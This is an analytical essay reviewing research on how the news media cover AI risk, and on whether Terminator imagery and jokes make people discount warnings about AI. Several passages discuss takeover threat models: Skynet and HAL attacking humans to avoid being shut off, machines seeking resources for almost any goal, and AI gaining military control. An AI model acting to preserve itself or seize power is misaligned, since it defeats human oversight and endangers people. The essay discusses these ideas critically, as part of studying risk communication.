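In 2020 the researchers Garvey and Maskal gave the name "Terminator Syndrome" to the belief that negative coverage, especially imagery from the *Terminator* films, is to blame for public fear of AI. They thought this belief could itself do harm, because experts who expect hostile coverage may avoid journalists and the public. They tested the claim that coverage was negative by running news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google tool for sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text's wording is. The scores did not support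 the claim.

This is reasonable evidence against the view that the press as a whole has been hostile to AI. It is weaker evidence about Terminator-style coverage, because the scores measure an article's wording and not its pictures, and an average over six decades can hide a minority of frightening stories. The scoring tool is another weakness. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) objected that such studies often rely on black-box tools, which makes it hard to work out why a text got its score.

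For *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues analysed 818 images that six German print outlets published with articles on AI in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The images showed people more often than robots. However, the articles covered AI in general, so the result doesn't show which images editors choose for stories about extinction. The Terminator picture the BBC used in 2012 could be typical of those stories and still be rare among all AI images.

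Most other researchers who studied the years before ChatGPT agree with Garvey and Maskal about tone. Nielsen reports that Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found a strong increase in the amount of coverage, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Many of these studies probably share material, which would make them weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ryazanov and colleagues surveyed the field and found that several of the most comprehensive studies, including Fast and Horvitz's, drew mainly on the New York Times.

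The average tone of AI coverage also depends on which AI topics are in the news. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found coverage of AI in medical screening far more positive than AI coverage in general. If a newspaper runs more stories about software that reads scans, its average tone will improve, even if its reporters write about extinction the same way as before.

### Either side of ChatGPT

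Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded whether each article focused more on benefits or on costs, and they usually agreed with one another. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

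This apparent mild promotion largely reflects the Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most positive of the three papers. Benefits led costs by 58% to 27% in the Journal, while costs led by 50% to 29% in the Post. If the three papers counted equally, the totals would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

The drawbacks of AI that the articles raised were mostly practical. More than half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Five mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, usually in claims that someone was exaggerating. The count's main weakness is its narrow sample, which covers one year of three elite American newspapers.

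Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. To capture the news that most people see, they used 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail, Forbes and the Times of India. They found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after.

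A program then marked the semantic frames in the roughly 49,000 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame, which is narrower than Entman's frames, is the kind of situation a word calls up, along with the roles people and things play in it. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" the program marked a warning and identified the artists as the people giving it. The researchers picked out the frames connected with danger, including crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles containing at least one of these rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards.

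Part of that rise may come from more mentions of AI per article. The average rose from about nine before the launch to twelve after it, which gave the program more chances to find a word suggesting danger. But danger also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and extra mentions alone would not cause that.

The change was larger when people read the sentences. Two annotators read 200 sentences containing danger language from each period and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the others, the writer was neutral or presented AI as a protection against some other harm. Combined with the rise in danger language, this suggests that the share of language presenting AI as dangerous grew to roughly two and a half times its earlier level.

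Fraud, abuse and other specific misuses account for much of the increase. Vague threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These sentences mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what might happen. Readers may take such phrases to mean extinction, a lost job or a fake email, and the count doesn't measure how they interpret them.

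The comparison's main weakness is its mix of sites. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on MSN date from before ChatGPT's launch, and the five Indian sites had also published very little by then. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from more sites covering AI, rather than from any one site changing how it wrote about it. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the shift.

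British headlines from the same spring were even gloomier. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from UK outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The most common theme was "impending danger", with 37% of headlines. Another 26% explained something, 13% were about useful abilities, and 11% were about errors or misuse. There were few differences between left-leaning and right-leaning papers. The share of "impending danger" headlines was also similar in two very different papers, at 47% in the Times and 50% in the Daily Star, a tabloid.

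The 37% is not a measure of extinction stories. One of Roe and Perkins's example headlines, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", is about employment. Their collection also ended on the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement. And they read only headlines, which can be far more alarming than the articles, as the New York Times headline about worried scientists was in 2009.

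### Extinction among the other risks

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, separated worry about extinction from other worries about AI in 42,853 English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. About 38% of the articles (16,312) reported at least one harm.

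| Kind of risk | Share of the articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could fall into several categories. About 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample, fell into the existential risk category. The sample includes the spring of 2023, when warnings about extinction were most prominent, so this figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press talked about little else.

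Right-biased outlets, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets. They mentioned environmental risk less often, in 0.7% of articles compared with 2.4%. The gap in existential risk mentions is small, and geography may explain some of it. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share of articles mentioning existential risk, at 9%, while the Asian sample contained only 25 articles from right-biased outlets. Right-leaning outlets' generally more negative tone may also contribute. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that right-leaning American outlets wrote more negative headlines than left-leaning ones throughout 2000 to 2019, on all kinds of subjects.

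I wouldn't treat existential risk's fifth place as exact, because the ranking covers only six of the twelve categories Allaham and colleagues began with. They kept the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases marked by human coders. Even so, when they checked 1,060 harms by hand, the model had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links.

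*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used 31,252 articles from the same period and a different list of risks. Social, economic and environmental harms, which this list groups together, again came first. In the American sample, left-biased outlets wrote most about those harms and right-biased outlets wrote most about criminals and others misusing AI, so machines escaping control were not the main subject for either group. This is not really independent confirmation, because the researchers used the same database and much the same method. They also retrieved only 17.5% of the articles this time.

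Unlike these studies, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared how favourably the press covers AI and other subjects. Its sample was 8,924 articles about AI that twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024, plus 4,000 articles on other subjects. Two language models judged the tone of each article and the moral a reader might draw from it.

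In North America, about 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with about 41% of the articles on other subjects. In the other three regions, between 13% and 15% of AI articles were negative, and the other news was at least as negative. North American journalists wrote more negatively than journalists elsewhere about other subjects as well as AI.

North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, which they take as a sign that general negativity explains much of the difference. The adjustment may remove too much, since a story about something going wrong will usually have both a negative tone and a cautionary moral, whoever writes it.

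Another flaw is that the comparison articles are not a random sample of the news. Piper and Pearman drew them from search results for "AI" that turned out to be about something else, such as the airline Air India. This helped match the two groups by length and section, but articles that mention AI in passing may be gloomier or more cheerful than the rest of the newspaper.

News stories still usually present AI in a business context. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. A business-minded view of the technology dominated everywhere, and risk and ethics came second in Europe and North America. CARMA, a media-monitoring firm, analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for *Perceptions of AI* (2026). It summed up the change in coverage as a shift from "productivity tool to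 strategic infrastructure", which fits business reporting better than stories about an AI catastrophe.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. A story's subject, its tone and how seriously the writer takes the danger can vary independently, as four texts from earlier sections show.

| Text | Subject | Tone | Treatment of the danger |
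|---|---|---|---|
| The invented joke about the toaster | Extinction | Cheerful | A joke |
| The invented straight report | Extinction | Grim | A claim to weigh |
| Grossman's TIME cover story | Immortality | Hopeful | A brief aside |
| Horgan's 2010 column | The Singularity | Hostile | Absent |

None of the studies above coded the last column, which is needed to separate the robot-apocalypse frame from the serious-risk frame. Sorting by subject would group the toaster joke with the straight report, while sorting by tone would group the joke with Grossman and the straight report with Horgan.

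Sentiment software is particularly bad at recognising jokes. A tool that scores wording might rate Ken Jennings's line about computer overlords, written after he lost to Watson, as positive because it contains the word "welcome". A current language model would probably identify the joke if asked to look for one. Piper and Pearman asked their models to identify a moral, a tone and the industries involved, but not whether the writer was joking. Roe and Perkins had a humour category, which held 4% of their headlines, but it was for stories in which people used AI to be amusing, such as a ChatGPT comedy routine about Grimsby and Cleethorpes.

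Counting words for danger can pick up articles that aren't about AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes an article that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had mentioned its "beneficial use". In a sample of 20 articles from a topic about data and security, 11 were about risks from AI.

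Two people can also describe the same numbers differently. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines around the world in which most were neutral and more of the rest were negative than positive. Someone could cite that as proof that the press is calm or that it is against AI. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and argued that the press spreads fear of AI even if frightening headlines are a small share of the total. They may be right, since people can remember one alarming headline and forget ten dull ones, but a count of headlines can't show that the coverage makes readers more afraid.

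### The industry as a source

AI coverage relies heavily on a small number of people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars accounted for 70% of the media space. They also cite a sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets in which one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200. Critics disagree about which small group is a cause for concern.

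Nielsen worries about the industry's influence on coverage. His main evidence is a 2018 Reuters Institute study of British coverage, led by J. Scott Brennen. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites researchers in Canada who found few critical voices in the established press, which covered AI more as business than as science. He concludes that journalists often take claims about what AI can do at face value.

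Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people quoted in each article had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and they included university researchers describing their own inventions among those who did. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

But an article's subject could explain both its sources and its tone, so quoting a company may not be what makes the article positive. A reporter covering a new product that works will naturally call the company that made it, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. The 12% is also only five of 41 articles.

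About a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI still focused mainly on its drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. The share was 38% at the New York Times and 7% at the Wall Street Journal. Across all three papers, complaints that AI had fallen short were more common than grand promises about it.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit also dispute the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes their study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found plenty of conflict and uncertainty in the coverage, and comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons in all three papers. The coverage shared an assumption that AI was coming whatever anyone did. Magalhães thinks this assumption still served the big technology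 companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

The criticism that coverage treats AI's arrival as certain is better than the one about hype, because it also applies to frightening stories. A reporter who writes that AI will arrive and may kill everyone is still telling readers that it will arrive. Two of the three "impending danger" headlines that Roe and Perkins give as examples reported warnings from people selling AI. Elon Musk warned of "annihilation" while preparing to launch a chatbot, and the head of OpenAI told American senators about "significant harm". A study that counted industry sources and assumed they were promoting AI would misclassify both headlines, though Emily Bender might argue that such warnings do promote AI.

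Researchers have cited the 2018 British study in support of both views. Nielsen cites it to show that coverage follows the industry. Roe and Perkins cite work by Brennen from the same year as evidence that British journalists concentrated on sensational threats to the world and neglected more urgent dangers. Both could be true of the same newspapers if reporters rewrote press releases on most days and occasionally ran a story about killer robots.

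### The movement as a source

Other critics think the stories about extinction come from a small movement. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says the rationality community and effective altruism shape the discussion of AI risk. The rationality community includes the readers of LessWrong, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Freethink criticizes reporters for passing on the warnings without telling readers about the links to these communities. It cites TIME's "The End of Humanity" cover and a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up "like the Terminator" as examples of the panic.

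Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls the result the "AI panic". According to Nielsen, she has documented journalists following the old rule that "if it bleeds, it leads", and argues that stories about future extinction draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and the energy and water that AI uses. Experiments are needed to test whether the stories affect readers' attention this way.

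Critics have raised a similar objection to fellowships that pay reporters to cover AI with money from donors who fear extinction. A newsroom can reply that its own editors assign and check the work, and that the grant may pay for reporting it could not otherwise afford. Even then, a funder could influence coverage by choosing which reporters can afford to specialise in AI and what they learn in training.

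The critics are right that a small group and its donors kept the argument going for years. Readers deserve to know that, just as they deserve to know when a quoted expert works for Google. But who funded an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound, and by 2023 Hinton and Bengio were making it too.

The counts are also some evidence against the stronger version of this criticism, that the movement and its money largely explain the coverage. The movement had donors, conferences and research groups well before July 2021, yet Vicsek and colleagues found extinction mentioned in only a few of the articles from the following twelve months. If the movement's influence largely explained the coverage, we would expect more. The release of ChatGPT and the warnings from company leaders fit the timing of the surge better.

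This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim. When editors suddenly wanted stories about dangerous AI in 2023, the movement had spent two decades preparing people who could explain the danger to reporters, and its critics had fewer such people ready. To test for that kind of influence, researchers would have to record who is quoted in each article on AI risk and who funds those people, then compare articles by reporters on fellowships with articles by colleagues on the same beat who don't have them.

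## Do jokes and film images make people take AI risk less seriously?

Nobody has shown that jokes and film images make people take AI risk less seriously, but researchers have tested very little of this claim. No published experiment appears to have tested jokes about extinction from AI. The most similar experiments used frightening film images or the phrase "killer robots", and found small effects or none on people in general.

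Critics say the jokes and pictures could do harm in several ways. Readers may decide that a funny article isn't meant seriously. They may picture the wrong danger, find it absurd and never consider the real argument. Experts may keep quiet to avoid being laughed at, so the public never hears the argument from people it would trust. An experiment on readers could miss that last effect.

### Discounting the message

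People may understand and even enjoy a message but dismiss it as a joke that has no bearing on what they should believe. Communication researchers call this message discounting. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne published two studies of it in 2007. In one, 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Humour was associated with liking Maher more, reading more closely and arguing back less, all of which should make a message more persuasive, but it was also associated with more discounting.

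That study could only show that these reactions occurred together. In the other study, 204 undergraduates read a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The researchers varied how funny it was and whether they attributed it to Rock. Students discounted the humorous versions more than the serious ones, although they thought about both in similar depth. The humorous versions were no more persuasive at first, but they had become more persuasive a week later.

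Psychologists call this delayed gain a sleeper effect. A common explanation is that people remember an argument longer than their reason for distrusting it. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that the gain was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message. It was also larger when they encountered the reason for distrusting the message after the message rather than before. A joke in a headline comes before the argument, so readers may never pay enough attention to the argument to remember it.

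Nabi and colleagues did not test jokes about AI, and the comedians they studied differed from most of the reporters who joked about AI. Maher and Rock used jokes to make a point, so students who discounted the jokes also discounted the point. When Horgan called the Singularity the "rapture of the geeks", he was mocking the people giving the message, so a reader who decided he was only joking would have less reason to dismiss those people.

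The theory therefore applies best to articles that contain both a joke and a real warning, such as the invented report about the toaster, where the joke might make the whole subject look trivial. Research on advertising for good causes partly supports this, finding that humour can trivialise a serious message. But humour can also make people like an advertisement more and share it, so a trivialised warning might still have more effect than a solemn one if it reaches far more people.

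### Picturing the wrong danger

Yudkowsky has warned since 2007 against what he calls generalising from fictional evidence. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good film, so a film is not a sample of what might really happen. Even people who know *The Terminator* is fiction may start from its plot when they think about AI, and only ask how reality might differ. The warning applies to worried people as well as dismissive ones, because neither HAL's murders nor the silliness of a time-travelling robot is evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

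Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on the subject, because people who imagine robots with guns that hate humanity will naturally find the risk ridiculous. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Javorsky said that when the institute began talking about the risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

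In a well-known version of the objection to evil machines, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". In 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, quoted this in an article in which he argued that AI is not an existential threat.

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to Shermer that no serious expert was worried about an evil machine. Torres illustrated the danger of an indifferent one with builders who destroy ant colonies to make room for a suburb. Shermer had also argued that an AI without feelings couldn't want anything. Torres answered with the researcher Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to hit its target.

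Pinker and the people he criticised both hold that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't determine what the goals are. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. His opponents accept that, but add the Singularity Institute's claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. The dispute should be about that claim, which an argument about alpha males doesn't address.

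It is unclear whether films caused the misunderstanding. Torres recalls one AI safety researcher begging somebody to tell Pinker to read "anything on the issue that isn't a news story", which suggests that the researcher blamed the press. But Pinker could have formed the same view without reading any news stories. Shermer also doubted the risk because he expected AI to improve gradually, leaving people time to see a superintelligence coming, and explaining that nobody fears a hateful robot would not have answered that objection.

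Films have plenty of opportunity to mislead people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. But the question didn't separate films from the other sources, and the answers don't show what anyone learned. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022), based on interviews with 25 scholars who work on AI and its future, reports that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. These scholars often deal with public misunderstandings, so their opinion has some value, but the study did not test the public.

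Critics also disagree about whether these images make people too afraid of AI or not afraid enough. The Social Science Research Council's *Better Images of AI* (2023) warns that pictures inspired by science fiction may sow fear, and that pictures of robots hide the people responsible for the technology. Piper worries that such images make the danger seem laughable. Some researchers blame *Terminator* coverage for public fear of AI. Garvey and Maskal named this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and did not find support for it when they scored the tone of the news. If the same picture frightens some readers and amuses others, a survey might find almost no change in average concern.

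### Experts who keep quiet

Huw Price worries mainly about how ridicule affects scientists. His *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject has such a bad name that anyone who looks at it with an open mind risks being thought a crank. Respectable scientists therefore stay away, which makes the subject look even less respectable.

Mockery can delay the acceptance of a good idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren eventually won a Nobel prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and Price suggests that patients would have had better treatment sooner if other scientists had listened earlier. Science usually corrects such mistakes in the end, but if scientists wrongly dismiss a warning about a catastrophe, the correction may come too late.

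*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) proposes a rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. It also describes how NASA received the engineers' warning before the Challenger disaster. When their company at first recommended a delay, a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Fear of scorn had not stopped the engineers from speaking, but NASA's pressure swayed the managers who had to decide.

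Price has some experience of this problem with AI. In *Calling Attention to Elephants* (Price, 2024), he recalls arranging an invitation for Jaan Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge in February 2012. Some of the organisers feared the subject was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. Price told Martin Rees that some of the risks they hoped to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and thought this made the work more important. The founders meant their centre to lend Cambridge's reputation to neglected subjects.

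The organisers had these doubts nine months before the headlines about robot uprisings, so those headlines can't have caused them. The doubts could have come from earlier jokes or from the organisers' own judgement of a speculative idea.

*Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir, attributes much of the scorn for AI risk to rivalry between schools of research rather than to jokes or films. In its account, colleagues wrote off Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warned about AI, because they associated him with an older style of AI research. Reporters were keen to hear from the leaders of the newer style, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who were the most eminent people available to quote and who all played the danger down.

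Films give scientists a way to mock one another. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes the cryptography expert Matthew Green, who divides the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". In another field, ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018) reports that security researchers were long reluctant to admit how much they liked science fiction because they were "fearful of not appearing sufficiently serious", but that references to it had since become more acceptable, even in serious writing.

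It is hard to find evidence that fear of ridicule has kept scientists from talking about AI risk, because those who kept quiet made no public statements to quote. A confidential survey of AI researchers could measure how many have avoided the subject for this reason, and whether they feared ridicule from reporters or from colleagues. Without that kind of data, we have only anecdotes from people who did speak.

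Price's most detailed example, cold fusion, also shows why scientists are wary of unpopular ideas. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, which most physicists reject. Price has followed the field since 2011. In 2015 he thought it would soon be mainstream, and he was impressed by reports of a reactor built by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi. Two years later he attended a demonstration in Stockholm that gave him little confidence. A research programme funded by Google re-examined the field and got mainly negative results.

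Price replies that a reckless driver is still reckless if nobody gets hurt, so scientists can be wrong to ignore a claim even if it turns out to be false. That is reasonable, but scientists can't investigate everything, and he accepts that far more fringe ideas fail than succeed. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from AI that might wipe out the species. By that standard, a great many strange warnings would deserve investigation. The standard is a good argument against laughing at a warning before looking into it, but experts can't use it to decide which of a hundred warnings to look into first.

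### Skynet in a survey

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of film images in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

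The researchers separately varied the pictures. People saw no picture, the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking personal robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the hostile AI from an *Avengers* film). Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

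| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Frightening sentence | 2.41 |

Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically reliable, and it was small (0.18 points). The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one.

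Of the sixteen groups, the one that saw Skynet with the sentence about the end of humanity was the least supportive of AI. If the image had made people laugh off the sentence, we would expect that group to be fairly relaxed about AI, so this is some evidence against the idea that film images make a warning ridiculous. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to make of the pictures alone, and used the matching text to interpret them.

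I wouldn't make too much of the half-point gap, though. It is the difference between the two most extreme of the sixteen groups, a comparison that tends to exaggerate differences, and those groups saw different sentences as well as different pictures. If the groups were roughly equal in size, only about 140 people saw the villains with the frightening sentence. The survey also measured support for AI rather than belief in the danger, and someone could oppose AI because it might take jobs but still think extinction was a silly idea. Nobody in the experiment read a joke. The sentence about the end of humanity was solemn, so the result is better evidence about a serious article with a Terminator picture than about a funny one.

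Most people in the survey probably already knew these films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents said they had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. One more picture may not change the mind of someone who has known about *The Terminator* for thirty years. If so, the experiment could find no effect from a picture even if decades of films had shaped the views of everyone in it, including those who saw no picture.

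### Asking about killer robots

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied how science fiction influences attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons killer robots, and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. In a summary of their 2018 study on the politics site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter say they asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

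Neither thinking about films first nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. But this happened only among the keenest fans. Most people who explained their opposition gave moral or practical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

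In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that support for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was the same whether the question used that name or a drier description. The name did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign, so it may have influenced editors more than the public.

Young and Carpenter's result for the fans is partly a correlation. People who watch dozens of films about robots may differ from everyone else in other ways, so the films may not have caused their views. People who watch more science fiction aren't always more hostile to technology, either. In a 2022 American survey, they were more supportive of AI image generators.

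Opposition to the weapons is also a poor measure of concern about extinction from AI. A person can oppose an armed drone without believing that any machine will escape human control, and understanding why a robot with a gun is dangerous doesn't require a theory of machine goals. If films make the argument about machines indifferent to people harder to understand, this survey would not have detected it.

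Stories can shift opinions when people spend more time with them. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics, although conventional wisdom had predicted that it would. The experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that fiction about AI could also affect opinions, perhaps in unexpected ways. Researchers have since tested headlines that present AI as a catastrophic risk, but those were warnings rather than jokes.

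### The case for the Terminator

Some people who worry about AI think advocates should stop complaining about *The Terminator*. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer using the name skluug reduces the argument for AI risk to the claims that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skluug argues that these claims also make stories about dangerous AI plausible enough to enjoy, so a person who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* has understood something important. Telling them they are wrong may leave them confused and feeling stupid.

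The essay also disputes the usual account of the film, in which Skynet attacks people out of hatred. In the first *Terminator*, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, people panic and try to switch Skynet off, and it fights back. HAL similarly turns on the crew in *2001* because they discuss disconnecting it. These attacks can be explained by self-preservation, without hatred. That explanation is close to the Singularity Institute's own argument that a machine has reason to preserve itself whatever its goal. Critics, skluug suggests, may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague.

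Skluug accepts several objections to comparing AI risk with The Terminator: time travel is silly, Skynet isn't very clever for a superintelligence, and people have a fair chance of beating it, presumably because the plot requires it. But if a real superintelligence would be cleverer and harder to beat, the real danger is worse than the one in the film, which makes this an odd reason to tell people not to think of the film.

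Other advocates expect a disaster that doesn't resemble a war. Dylan Matthews of the news site Vox contrasted *The Terminator* with AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenarios, in which AI systems gain influence. Matthews took this to mean influence over people, but Christiano had meant power more generally, with control of the military as a central example. In a comment under skluug's essay, someone who appears to be Matthews admitted that they hadn't seen the film for a while when they wrote the article.

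The philosopher Toby Ord credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with news of a comet hitting Jupiter, with helping to win support for work on asteroid risk. skluug acknowledges that Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. Astronomers could also point to a real collision, whereas there was no comparable event in AI.

Skluug's last argument is that advocates should be honest that the idea of machines wiping out humanity sounds crazy, and then explain why it might be true. If they deny the comparison with films, perhaps mainly to avoid sounding crazy, and then describe just that outcome, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocates are hiding something.

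I find skluug's argument more persuasive about conversation than about pictures. When someone asks about the film, the speaker can discuss why Skynet attacked. A photograph of a metal skull with red eyes above an article leaves out the reason for the attack. Yudkowsky, whom skluug quotes as an opponent, complained in 2018 about journalists who put "a picture of the Terminator" on every article. An advocate could agree with both of them by discussing the plot and asking editors to drop the picture.

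The choice of film matters too. The BBC's *AI threats* reports that the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement used *WALL-E* to illustrate one of their concerns, that people might become completely dependent on machines. The humans in that film are happy, and they became helpless without any violence from robots. This suggests that the organisers objected less to film comparisons in general than to films that illustrate the wrong risk.

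Skluug offers no measurements and disclaims any expertise. Bingaman and colleagues' results fit skluug's essay a little better than they fit Piper's fear, because the film villains did not make people more relaxed about AI. But the experiment didn't measure whether people understood the danger better, which is skluug's main claim.

### A robot overlord at Cambridge

The science and science fiction site io9 covered Price's centre in a mostly serious item with a joking phrase in its headline, *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*. "Robot overlord" recalls the computer overlords that Ken Jennings welcomed after losing to Watson. The short text introduces Price and Rees, and quotes the Associated Press on scientists who thought the danger deserved serious study. The writer then wonders whether people will take Price and his colleagues seriously.

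A reader who knows the overlords joke may decide from the first three words that the item is light entertainment, then skip the rest or read it without changing any beliefs, which would be message discounting. If the reader does take in the argument, the joke may matter less after a week, as it did for the students who read Chris Rock. The joke comes before the explanation, and the writer's doubt about whether anyone will listen comes after it. Kumkale and Albarracín found the second order more favourable to a delayed gain in persuasion, so the two cues might work differently.

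"Robot overlord" also suggests a metal tyrant who enjoys ruling people, but the rest of the io9 headline corrects this by stating that malevolence isn't necessarily the problem. The headline therefore uses a misleading image to introduce the right idea, much as skluug recommends. Another headline in the Practical Ethics collection, "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University", includes no such correction. Someone who read only that headline could easily conclude that some professors were preparing for a war with robots, and laugh at them.

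A young computer scientist who is thinking of working on AI risk may understand the argument and not find the headline funny. But the item shows that even a Cambridge professor who takes up the subject can appear under the words "robot overlord", with a journalist wondering in print whether anyone will take him seriously. Avoiding the subject would be a sensible way to protect a career. The item could also encourage the computer scientist, because it shows that Price and Rees were willing to be publicly associated with the subject.

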